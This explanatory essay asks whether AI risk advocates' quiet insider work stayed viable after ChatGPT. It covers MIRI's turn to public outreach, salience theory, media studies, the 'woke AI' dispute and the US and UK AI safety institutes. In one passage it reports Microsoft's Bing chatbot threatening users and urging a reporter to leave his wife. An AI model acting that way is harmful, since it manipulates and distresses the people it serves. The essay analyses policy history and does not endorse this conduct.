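# Whether quiet work on AI risk was still possible after ChatGPT

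## What quiet work was, and the three claims in dispute

AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the loss of human control. A fairly small circle of researchers, writers and donors worried about it long before most governments did. Until late 2022 most of them did quiet work: technical research, private advice to companies and officials, getting experts into useful posts, and drafting technical rules. They rarely sought public attention. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within months AI was on front pages and in legislative hearings. People in the circle have argued since about whether quiet work was the right choice. Some hold that public attention would have come whatever they did, and that a political backlash would have followed. Others think they should have gone to the public years earlier, before anyone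 had organised against them.

### The habit and the reasons for it

*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, calls the older approach an "inside game". People took jobs at the companies that build the most capable models and did safety research there, or went into government and think tanks, where they could argue for caution.

The best inside account comes from Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) appeared three weeks after ChatGPT but drew on many months of earlier conversations, so it describes the habit more or less as it stood before the public joined the discussion. Grace wrote that people around her had dismissed or ignored any proposal to slow AI down on purpose, although most accepted that they should not speed it up. She agreed with another writer that there was a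 "quasi-taboo" on the subject. In her sketch of the community's history, people spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, give up, and then reject the idea of stopping the dangerous kind because that would mean coordinating too many people.

Grace warned that she was describing a large community from one person's perspective, and that some versions of the idea did get serious attention under other names. Her subject was slowing AI, which doesn't always require publicity. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would achieve a decent slowdown, and people could attempt that in private. But the neglected options on her list included going on television, writing opinion pieces and stigmatising risky research, and several of the objections she had collected are also reasons for keeping quiet.

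One was that the public seemed out of reach, and that if advocates could hardly convince AI professors, they had no hope of convincing any sizable share of humanity. Grace thought this was wrong. She had discussed AI risk with Uber drivers and her therapist without much trouble, and a makeup artist had ranted at length about the dangers of advanced AI. Conversations like these show that strangers will entertain the idea, but not that they would vote on it or keep believing it once somebody paid to argue the other side. Grace also conceded that most people did not seem to consider AI risk the most pressing problem in the world.

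Another worry was that ideas would be distorted as they spread. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism had come to distrust the mass media. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many people working on AI risk came out of it.) Vaughan ranked channels by how faithfully they pass on ideas, which depends on how many ideas they can carry and in what depth, whether the speaker gets useful feedback, and whether the setting lets anyone change their mind. A long conversation does well on all of these and a political row on Twitter does badly. The cautionary example was "earning to give", the advice that some people should take well-paid jobs in order to donate, which got 15 pages in a philosophy journal but was reduced in a headline to "Join Wall Street. Save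 the world."

Vaughan then borrowed a model from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which making people aware of an idea without making them like it wins some converts now but reduces the number who might ever convert. This is a real argument for waiting, but its main assumption is that many people would like the ideas if they understood them, and Vaughan offered no measurements. The post was also about effective altruism in general. The core idea of AI risk may be distorted less as it spreads, judging by how quickly Grace's strangers understood it.

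Another concern was keeping good relations with AI companies and researchers. Grace quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected that trying to slow research through regulation would fail, because everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases, and would make AI researchers see the safety people as enemies and Luddites. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose arguments she summarised, considered friendship with the people building AI a strategic asset because it helped get safety taken seriously inside the labs. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, attributed this closeness to a shared belief that humanity should be heading for a technological utopia. Grace answered that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, so urging caution is hardly a betrayal of them. If people feared retaliation, she thought they should call it that. She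 added that many people outside the AI safety community could have campaigned without risking any friendships.

The remaining reason was that politicisation is hard to undo. An issue becomes partisan when people begin to take their position on it from their party. Felix De Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US told Transformer that this had happened to climate change in America and that his own cause had to avoid it "at all costs". De Simone wants a mass movement, so the fear cannot have been just an excuse for avoiding public campaigning. Brexit shows how fast an issue can become too public for quiet work. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults put Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) recounts how politicians and business groups pleaded after the referendum that the terms of withdrawal needed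 detailed technical work out of public view, and how they failed to make the subject private again.

### MIRI changes course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 and one of the oldest organisations in the field, openly gave up the quiet approach. MIRI (2024) says it had mostly done alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and had aimed its outreach at people who might do such research themselves. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably now come before research, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called them the new top priority.

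Later that year, MIRI published a communications strategy that aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Well-wishers had advised the staff to hoard credibility and stay within the range of respectable opinion. The staff declined, writing that other organisations were already doing that, and that many people in them agreed with MIRI in private while putting out a watered-down message in public. MIRI also asked people who had known about the risk for years and "largely kept silent" to start talking to their friends and families, but it left protests and grass-roots organising to others.

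MIRI had changed its mind for two reasons. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, having already judged in 2020 that their own main research push had largely failed. They had also found the public and policymakers more receptive than they expected. An article by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in March 2023 was *TIME* magazine's most visited page for a week. This is decent evidence that a leading organisation had underestimated the public's interest, but much weaker evidence that the same audience existed in 2015. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote to the January announcement, arguing that technical work aimed at government advisers, regulators and lab decision-makers would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

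### Why attention changes who wins

Salience is how much attention an issue gets from the public, the media or politicians. It is separate from their opinion of the issue, since voters can be hostile to something they rarely think about. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper treats it as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues", a phrase that *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his work, quotes from his book.

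A frame is an account of what kind of problem an issue is and which considerations matter. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces Robert Entman's definition, in which framing means picking out some aspects of reality and making them prominent to promote a view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. Someone who thinks of AI as a possible extinction event will want different laws from someone who thinks of it as a race with China. An issue's salience can rise steeply while its frame remains unsettled.

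Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a theory of policy change on the observation that governments, like people, cannot attend to everything at once. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006), most issues spend most of their time in a subsystem, a community of specialists who bargain over small adjustments out of public view. Where a single interest dominates, the subsystem becomes a policy monopoly, protected by a simple, attractive image. Civilian nuclear power once had an image of economic progress and technical expertise, but the monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. In such cases, people who had stayed out of the subject feel qualified to step in, and the issue moves to Congress and the presidency. These institutions handle a few prominent matters at a time, and small events there can produce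 large changes in policy. The institutions created in such a period often outlast the attention. However, reaching the agenda does not guarantee reform, which can still stall at the point of decision.

On this account, quiet work was subsystem politics. It could shape what the specialists believed and what rules they had ready, but it gave advocates little influence over the newcomers who would take up the issue once it left the subsystem.

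Culpepper's theory is about who benefits when an issue gets little public attention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper 2011) studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several rich countries and concluded that organised managers got the rules they wanted more through their capacity to lobby and legislators' deference to them than through campaign donations. Morgan and Ibsen quote his summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes part of how this happens. Governments refer obscure questions to committees of experts, firms appoint or employ many of those experts, and hardly anyone outside objects. Groups with less money can win on an issue when they attract press coverage and public concern.

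Advocates avoided publicity partly to stay on good terms with AI companies and partly to keep the subject among people who understood it. If Culpepper is right, companies do best under those conditions, so advocates may have spent years working where their future opponents were strongest. The companies employed many of the relevant experts, including some of the safety researchers, and an official who wanted to understand a large model would probably end up asking someone who had built one.

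They can reply that before 2022 there was little legislation on catastrophic AI risk to fight over, so nobody was yet using the lack of public attention against them. They can also reply that private dealing can benefit groups other than business. Culpepper discusses research on Denmark in which powerful trade unions did well out of it. But Danish business gained too, by drawing "responsible" union leaders into elite networks, and Morgan and Ibsen describe union members rejecting parts of the resulting deals once the press and internal critics had shown who would lose.

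Even when an issue gets public attention, business does not reliably lose. Swiss voters approved an initiative against high executive pay by 67.9% in 2013, over business opposition, but soundly rejected a higher inheritance tax after companies warned that investment would leave. German banks deliberately drew public attention to their capital requirements, a technical question, by arguing that credit for small firms was at stake, and won looser rules. Morgan and Ibsen conclude that publicity often puts business and its opponents on a more equal footing but does not ensure that business loses.

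### Three claims, and what would test them

The arrival claim is that ChatGPT and the capability gains around it made AI salient, and would have done so whatever AI risk advocates did. Social scientists would call this cause exogenous, meaning outside the advocates' control. The claim is stronger if attention stayed flat through earlier publicity efforts, such as the open letters of 2015, and then rose right after ChatGPT's release, before advocates had mounted any new campaign. Surges that followed advocates' letters and articles would count against it. Timing alone may not settle the matter. When American federal crime policy expanded in the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together, and Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which was the primary cause.

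MIRI's account of 2023 comes close to the arrival claim, since it credits ChatGPT with widening what people in many groups were willing to discuss. But it also calls the public statements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, "pivotal". ChatGPT could have got people talking about AI, while advocates and their allies got some of them talking about extinction. ChatGPT's arrival was also not entirely independent of AI safety circles. As Grace noted, many people from those circles had gone to work on making AI more capable, and some were running the organisations doing that work.

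The backlash claim is that once AI was salient, organised opposition to AI risk advocates and their policies, chiefly from industry and its political allies, would have formed however the advocates behaved. This is different from public opposition to AI, which is voters' hostility to the technology itself, as when Hollywood writers strike over AI clauses or residents protest against a data center. The two can grow at the same time. A poll in which most people dislike AI is no evidence that the public has turned against the advocates, and it may even give industry more reason to spend money on fighting them.

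The backlash claim is worth testing in its strong version, that the opposition would have been about as large and as effective whatever advocates asked for and however they asked. The weak version, that there would have been some opposition regardless, is close to a truism, because somebody will object to any rule that costs money. The strong version would be more plausible if modest and sweeping proposals met similar resistance, or if opponents organised before there was a proposal to oppose. It would count against it if a narrower bill met much less opposition, or if companies that fought one measure accepted another.

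The early-framing claim is that deliberate publicity before ChatGPT would have set a lasting public understanding of AI before opponents organised. The publicity would have had to reach people who had little reason to listen, and the frame would have had to survive years of neglect and then well-funded contradiction. The claim can't be tested directly, but indirect evidence could come from any lasting effect of the 2014 to 2018 publicity on how people understood AI, from older scientific controversies in which one side spoke first, and from experiments that show people one frame and later its rival. If first frames fade within weeks, or party loyalty overrides them, the claim fails however much coverage advocates might have won.

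Someone can accept the arrival claim and reject the backlash claim. Attention could have come entirely from ChatGPT while the opposition formed in response to a particular bill, funder or tone. Theory does not show that the second claim follows from the first. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, describe much of politics as self-correcting: when policy moves too far against one group, that group mobilises and pushes it back. This makes some reaction likely, but it also suggests that the reaction depends on how far policy has moved, and so on what advocates ask for. In periods of rapid change, they argue, bandwagon effects replace this correction and early gains lead to further gains.

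The arrival claim is also compatible with the claim that early framing mattered, because when people start paying attention does not determine what they will believe. If the attention was coming regardless, silence could not have kept the issue obscure, and an account of the problem already in circulation would have been more useful. The two claims conflict only if "whatever advocates did" means that nobody outside specialist circles would have listened before 2022. Early publicity would then have had to work through the journalists, officials and politicians who later explained AI to everyone else, and quiet work could also have reached many of them.

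## ChatGPT's release and the first four months of attention

The cleanest test of the arrival claim is the sixteen-week period from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 22 March 2023, the date on an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, organised this "pause letter", which was the advocates' first large public act after the release. A few individuals had spoken up sooner (Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a bleak interview to a cryptocurrency podcast in February), but nobody had mounted a campaign, so whatever politicians and the press did about AI in those weeks was not a response to one.

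### The baseline

By 2022, AI was already getting attention from Congress and the press. According to the AI Index (2021), Stanford's yearly report of AI statistics, mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled between the 115th Congress (2017 and 2018) and the 116th (2019 and 2020). That count covers AI of every kind, and catastrophe does not appear to have been a prominent topic. The five AI ethics stories that got the most attention in 2020 were about a European white paper, Google's dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru, a United Nations ethics committee, a Vatican ethics plan and IBM's exit from facial recognition.

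Press coverage had also grown from about 2014, when advocates and others publicized AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites one study of leading English-language outlets that found a decline after 2018. So AI in general was getting attention before ChatGPT, contrary to the simplest version of the arrival claim. Congress had already started to notice AI, and ChatGPT sped this up.

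Some evidence from before the release bears on whether politicians follow the public on a technical subject. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress sent in those years, and 5,773 articles from The New York Times. Schiff used keyword lists to separate three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition with China. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, roughly the size of an ordinary fluctuation, Congress tweeted about AI 22% more than its weekly average. The increase was 20% for innovation, 13% for ethics (not statistically distinguishable from zero), and close to zero for competition. A second statistical model, which followed the public, the newspaper and Congress together over successive weeks, gave much the same pattern.

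The effect is small in absolute terms, since 22% comes to about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. People who tag their posts #AI are not a representative sample of voters, and Schiff warns that outside events could have influenced both groups at once. Still, the results suggest that when the public gets interested in AI, members of Congress by default talk about it more, mostly in economic terms.

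Another of Schiff's results is more encouraging for quiet work. Over the three years, the share of AI tweets about ethics rose from almost none to about half in Congress, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% among the public. Someone other than the hashtag's users was influencing members. Experts and civil society groups are the obvious candidates, though Schiff did not test for them.

### The rise in coverage

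Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before the launch with coverage in the six months after. They searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian) and found 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, after removing duplicates and false hits. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, though their abstract gives the rise as tenfold. At most of the outlets, between half and three quarters of the AI articles published after the launch mentioned ChatGPT.

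They also ran software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Based on the monthly averages, the sites went from about 50 such articles a month to about 377, mostly because they published more articles about AI. Two annotators then read 400 sentences that used the language of danger, half from each period. The share that presented AI itself as the source of danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. New worries about fraud, abuse and cheating account for much of this change, but vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, to nearly 30%.

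The "after" period runs to 31 May 2023, ten weeks past the pause letter, so it includes Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and Sam Altman's Senate testimony as chief executive of OpenAI. The share of warnings tripled, but some of those warnings must have come from the letter and its aftermath. The volume of coverage is less open to this doubt, because the number of articles climbed clearly around the end of November and Google searches jumped at the same time. Ryazanov and colleagues make no causal claim, and they are right not to make one about the tone of the coverage.

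*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem because its data end on 1 February 2023. It analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from 1.6 million users in 117 countries, inferring users' occupations from their profiles and classifying each tweet's attitude to the chatbot. Programmers and people in mathematical jobs tended to join the conversation early and be enthusiastic, while people who write for a living came later and were more sceptical. The conversation became more critical over the two months mainly because sceptics joined it. Most early enthusiasts did not change their minds.

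This looks like the start of public opposition to AI, and it can be explained without AI risk advocates, since people could see a machine doing part of their job. The study measured attitudes to one product on one platform, so it doesn't show how many of these users had thought about extinction. But their occupations predicted their views as one would expect if they were mostly thinking about work.

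*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces published from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 that mentioned AI, 74 of which had AI as their subject. Three coders sorted them by whether the main argument concerned a long-term risk (hypothetical or existential), a short-term risk, or no risk. The number of pieces rose markedly from January 2023, and most of the growth in writing about risk concerned short-term risks.

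| Authors' affiliation | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Industry and academic together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

The study's published totals don't quite match its cells (the industry row adds up to 16), but only the first column, on long-term risk, matters here. Academics wrote most of the 11 pieces in it, and politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none. The academics were a small group. One mathematician wrote four of the pieces, and no computer scientist wrote any. With so few articles, two or three prolific writers could change the result. ChatGPT led to a debate about AI in Sweden, but the discussion of catastrophe depended on a few people who already held strong views.

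### What happened before the letter

Political reaction followed within weeks. The next table lists what politicians, regulators and commentators did. Several entries rely on press reports from the time: National Review (2023), the Washington Examiner, Fortune (2023), Bass (2023), in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone that its maker just publicly promised*, and Flux (2023), which quotes The Washington Post.

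| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | National Review accuses ChatGPT of left-wing bias | National Review |
| 23 January | Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, calls for a federal agency to regulate AI | The New York Times |
| 1 February | Altman admits that ChatGPT has "shortcomings around bias" | Washington Examiner |
| 3 February | Thierry Breton, a European commissioner, says ChatGPT shows the need for the EU's planned AI rules | Reuters |
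| 4 February | Senator Ted Cruz complains that ChatGPT will praise Fidel Castro but not him | Washington Examiner |
| 7 February | The Libs of TikTok account calls ChatGPT "woke"; Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot | Washington Examiner; Microsoft |
| 16 February | OpenAI publicly promises to fix ChatGPT's biases | Bass |
| 18 February | A Swedish opinion piece accuses leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette | Bruinsma and colleagues |
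| Late February | The activist Christopher Rufo directs his followers to "woke AI" | Flux |
| 27 February | The Information reports that Elon Musk is planning a rival to "woke" AI | Fortune |
| 8 March | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on advances in AI | House Oversight Committee |
| 12 March | Ezra Klein writes about experts' fears of existential risk | Bruinsma and colleagues |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Anthropic releases Claude | The companies |

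The loudest of these quarrels was about bias. It began with a piece by Nate Hochman of National Review, quoted by the blogger Patterico, that described an ideological bias built into ChatGPT. The chatbot would write a story in which Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election, but it refused the right-wing equivalents as misinformation. In a follow-up, Hochman asked for an open, democratic discussion of which values companies should build into such systems, a serious request that plenty of people on the left would have agreed with. Other conservatives were posting screenshots, which are weaker evidence because, as the Washington Examiner pointed out, slightly different wording could get a completely different answer.

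Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone 'Woke'* replied that experts had been warning for years about bias against minorities, and added that this bias had "given rise to the field of AI safety". That history is wrong, or at best true of a different field with a similar name. But Hochman quoted the sentence in National Review, and some readers there may have first met the phrase "AI safety" as a name for what made the chatbot left-wing. People worried about extinction did not have to do anything for the phrase to reach readers in this way.

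The complaint that ChatGPT was "woke" persisted, and a contributor to The American Mind was still examining it in July 2023 in *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"*. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, found that Fox News has since presented AI risk chiefly as a Chinese threat, as overreach by "the Left" and as a matter for individuals to handle. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order that requires AI companies doing business with the federal government to strip "ideological agendas" from their models (Michigan Public, *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, 2025). Ryazanov and colleagues found that only about 1% of the Fox News articles in their sample came from the six months before ChatGPT. For much of that audience the subject was new, and the charge of bias was among the first things they heard about it. The complaint's persistence fits the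 idea that early framings last, although powerful people also kept repeating this one.

So political conflict over AI began without an advocates' campaign. Musk complicates this account, because he had warned about AI risk for years, had co-founded OpenAI, and would sign the pause letter in March. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) quotes him calling the chatbot's alleged bias "a serious concern". He took part in the disputes over both bias and risk, and his fame probably helped both grow.

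None of this was yet a backlash against advocates. Cruz and Rufo were attacking a company's product, and companies had no pause or licensing scheme from the AI risk circle to fight. The closest thing to opposition came from Sweden. Six days after the Russian roulette piece, Göteborgs-Posten, the same newspaper, ran an article under a headline saying that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. One of its writers was Moa Johansson, a computer scientist who also co-wrote the Swedish study, in which another coder handled her articles. This was an argument among academics about priorities, and neither industry nor a political party had organised it. The evidence from these four months supports the arrival claim much better than the backlash claim.

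### Attention to AI and attention to AI risk

Of the events in this period, Bing's launch did the most to support the advocates' case. Microsoft's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, and within days of its launch users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a reporter for The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay by someone working on AI safety, describes a "furor" in the media and says that some sceptics began to take the dangers more seriously.

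The essay gives two examples. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, still doubted that they were intelligent but had grown more worried because OpenAI and Microsoft were deploying them so fast and pushing Google to do the same. Russ Roberts, who hosts an economics podcast with an older and more conservative audience, seemed persuaded of the existential risk after a guest, Erik Hoel, explained it gently and at length. These are only anecdotes, as the essay more or less concedes, but they suggest that an alarming product could by itself make people worry about recklessness, while they usually came to worry about extinction only after someone who already believed in the risk explained it to them.

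Klein's column supports the same conclusion. Bruinsma and colleagues mention it as part of the attention that followed the pause letter, but they date it ten days before the letter, so AI risk had reached the opinion pages of The New York Times without the letter. Klein's evidence that experts were worried, however, included a 2022 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts. Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors opened their 24 March article in the same newspaper with that survey. AI Impacts had done the survey as an ordinary piece of quiet work, and it was already available when columnists looked for a number.

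If nobody had done such work before ChatGPT's release, officials could reasonably have concluded that AI was useful and fairly easy to control, and that their job was to help companies build more of it. ChatGPT helped with homework, refused to explain how to build weapons, and apologised when corrected. Schiff's findings make that outcome more plausible, since before ChatGPT the public's interest was associated with congressional talk of innovation but not reliably with talk of ethics. Academics would still have written about bias, and writers about their jobs. AI would have received just as much attention, but AI risk might have stayed a specialist worry for another year or two, until some system frightened people badly enough.

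The claim that attention would have arrived anyway is therefore much stronger for AI than for AI risk. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users within two months. Advocates could not have stopped reporters from covering a product that popular, but they did affect whether the coverage mentioned catastrophe.

### How far the shock came from outside

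It is also hard to call ChatGPT exogenous, because people worried about AI risk helped bring it about. OpenAI's founders started it partly because of that worry. Altman, a co-founder, wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an email to Musk that May, later released in litigation, he doubted that anyone could stop people from developing it and thought it would be good if somebody other than Google got there first. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had done more than anyone to speed up advanced AI. He was partly teasing, but there is some truth in the claim.

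Safety researchers also developed the training method. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on human judgements. People choose the better of two samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is trained to score highly with that model. The researchers used the first version to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

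This training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, helped turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions, which was what appealed to the public. It also taught ChatGPT to decline certain requests, so it contributed to the refusals that conservatives were posting in February.

Christiano defended the research in January 2023, arguing that it had made little difference to the speed of AI progress because simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, work nearly as well. He also thought that withholding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. He was defending his own work, but his first point is plausible, since companies had a large commercial reason to make their models easier to use and would have kept trying methods until one worked.

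Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as their stated purpose. The company wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. This is Anthropic's own account, and it is flattering to the company. If the account is accurate, Anthropic's restraint delayed the public's first look at a good chatbot by perhaps six to eight months, until its competitor OpenAI released ChatGPT.

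Other companies had technology similar to ChatGPT's. Google's conversational model, LaMDA, made headlines in June 2022 when a Google engineer said it was sentient. Meta released a chatbot in August and a model for scientific text in November, and withdrew the second after three days of ridicule. An agreement to wait would have needed all of these companies, and each had reason to suspect the others. By 2022, restraint could have delayed public attention to AI but almost certainly not prevented it.

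The effect of a longer restraint is harder to judge. If people worried about AI risk had neither worked at AI laboratories nor funded them from 2015 on, OpenAI might never have existed. Google, whose researchers invented the design behind all these models in 2017, had less reason to rush out a chatbot because it already had a profitable search business. The public might not have seen one until 2024 or 2026. Even so, nobody has offered a believable account of how the technology could get much better without people ever noticing.

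How this affects the arrival claim depends on which choices one is judging. The choice between campaigning and keeping quiet had no visible effect on when ChatGPT came out. But much of the quiet work consisted of taking jobs at the leading companies and doing technical research there, which helped produce ChatGPT, or at least helped produce it sooner. To that extent, quiet workers brought on public attention they were not prepared for.

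### Whether anyone saw it coming

A shock from outside can still be foreseeable. In 2023 a longtime reader of LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who worry about AI risk write, asked *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* The reader wanted to know why nobody had spent the previous ten or fifteen years preparing media training, public materials and political contacts, even if it was too early to use them.

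Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, replied that he had seen the interest coming in 2022. He had long thought that once models passed a certain score on a broad test of knowledge, Google would see AI as a threat to its search business, and he expected that to happen in 2023. Before ChatGPT's release, he had also been at a rich person's party where well-connected guests were getting much more anxious about AI. He cut back on technical research to work on explaining the risks. He ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk, started a textbook, and finished a paper for a lay audience, which he held for months until GPT-4 came out.

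Another researcher, who worked at an industry lab, had assumed for years that the subject would go mainstream and that the quality of discussion would then fall. He had planned for this by advising people who make important decisions, and thought the plan had gone fairly well. But the suddenness surprised him. He had expected support to grow gradually, along with the community's requests, and in hindsight he wished more "huge asks" had been ready.

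Even the people who built ChatGPT did not expect a hit. They told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that they had released it as a research preview, although Rauchfleisch and colleagues describe the launch as a carefully staged media event. If the builders didn't know what would happen in the week after the release, outsiders could hardly have known the date. Hendrycks didn't predict the date either, but he predicted the direction and roughly the year, which was enough to act on.

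Forecasts recalled after the fact deserve some suspicion, but Hendrycks had the drafts and the competition as evidence of his. Several people in the thread raised hindsight bias, and one pointed out that the community might have prepared for many other futures by mistake. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor wrote that he had missed important developments in both Covid and AI. He felt that he could have foreseen them with a little more effort, but wasn't sure whether to trust that feeling.

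The best practical objection in the thread was that a communications plan would have gone out of date every couple of years, because nobody knew which policies to ask for or which counterarguments to answer. This seems right for a detailed plan written in 2015. The objection is much weaker for a plan written in the second half of 2022, when image generators were already popular, Anthropic had a chatbot it was choosing not to release, and a researcher could write a paper for the public and hold it for a few months until people wanted it.

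## Government insiders: the AI safety institutes in Washington and London

Quiet work had its best chance in 2023, when officials in Washington and London suddenly needed people who understood large language models. Many of the people available had spent years thinking about catastrophe. By the end of the year both governments had announced a public body to test the most capable models, and both soon hired from AI risk circles. In 2024 both governing parties lost power. The British body kept most of its work and changed its name slightly. The American one also survived, but in much worse condition, and some people in AI policy blame the insiders, arguing that quiet work in Washington produced the party division it was supposed to avoid.

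### Washington: a reporting rule and a small institute

The White House began in 2023 with voluntary commitments from leading developers on testing and securing their models. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, quotes Ben Buchanan, then President Biden's special adviser on AI, as saying that the G7 countries "built heavily upon" these commitments when they wrote a code of conduct for AI developers later that year. The countries told companies in the code to test for biological threats and even for "self-replicating" models, an idea rarely discussed outside specialist circles before then.

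Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made part of this compulsory. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, its protections against theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in just under twelve days.

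The drafters counted operations because a company can estimate the number before training starts, so the government could learn about a powerful model before it was built. The count is a crude guide to danger, since better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. The threshold was a technical number that hardly any voter would notice, which made it typical of quiet work.

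The reporting requirement was also weak, because a company could report that its model looked dangerous and then release it anyway. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and that law supported a demand for information more easily than a ban. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

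White House staff wrote the order with help from outside specialists, including researchers at RAND, a think tank with long ties to the Pentagon. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given money to OpenAI, was funding AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December it reported that the foundation had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Foundations had paid for experts in Washington for decades without much notice, but once AI had the public's attention, this kind of private access became national news.

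The government also needed people who could judge a safety test. In November 2023 Commerce announced an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the order at the White House, became its director. Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the training method later used for ChatGPT, became its head of AI safety in April 2024. That August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year the institute and its British counterpart had tested new models from both companies before release.

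The insiders had done all this without a vote in Congress, so a new president could undo it on his own. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, which ended the reporting duty. Kelly left within weeks. In June, Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Kraus, its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

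Despite this language, the renamed centre went on testing models for dangerous abilities. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes the centre's cooperation with the two companies as something Trump had asked for in his AI Action Plan of July 2025. OpenAI said that September that the centre's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The compulsory part disappeared, but voluntary testing continued, probably because the companies got free help from it and an administration worried about hackers and China saw it as useful.

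### London: a taskforce and a summit

In April 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced £100 million for what it first called the Foundation Model Taskforce. By June it had appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times in April calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". His appointment suggests that publicity doesn't always cause advocates to lose access to government.

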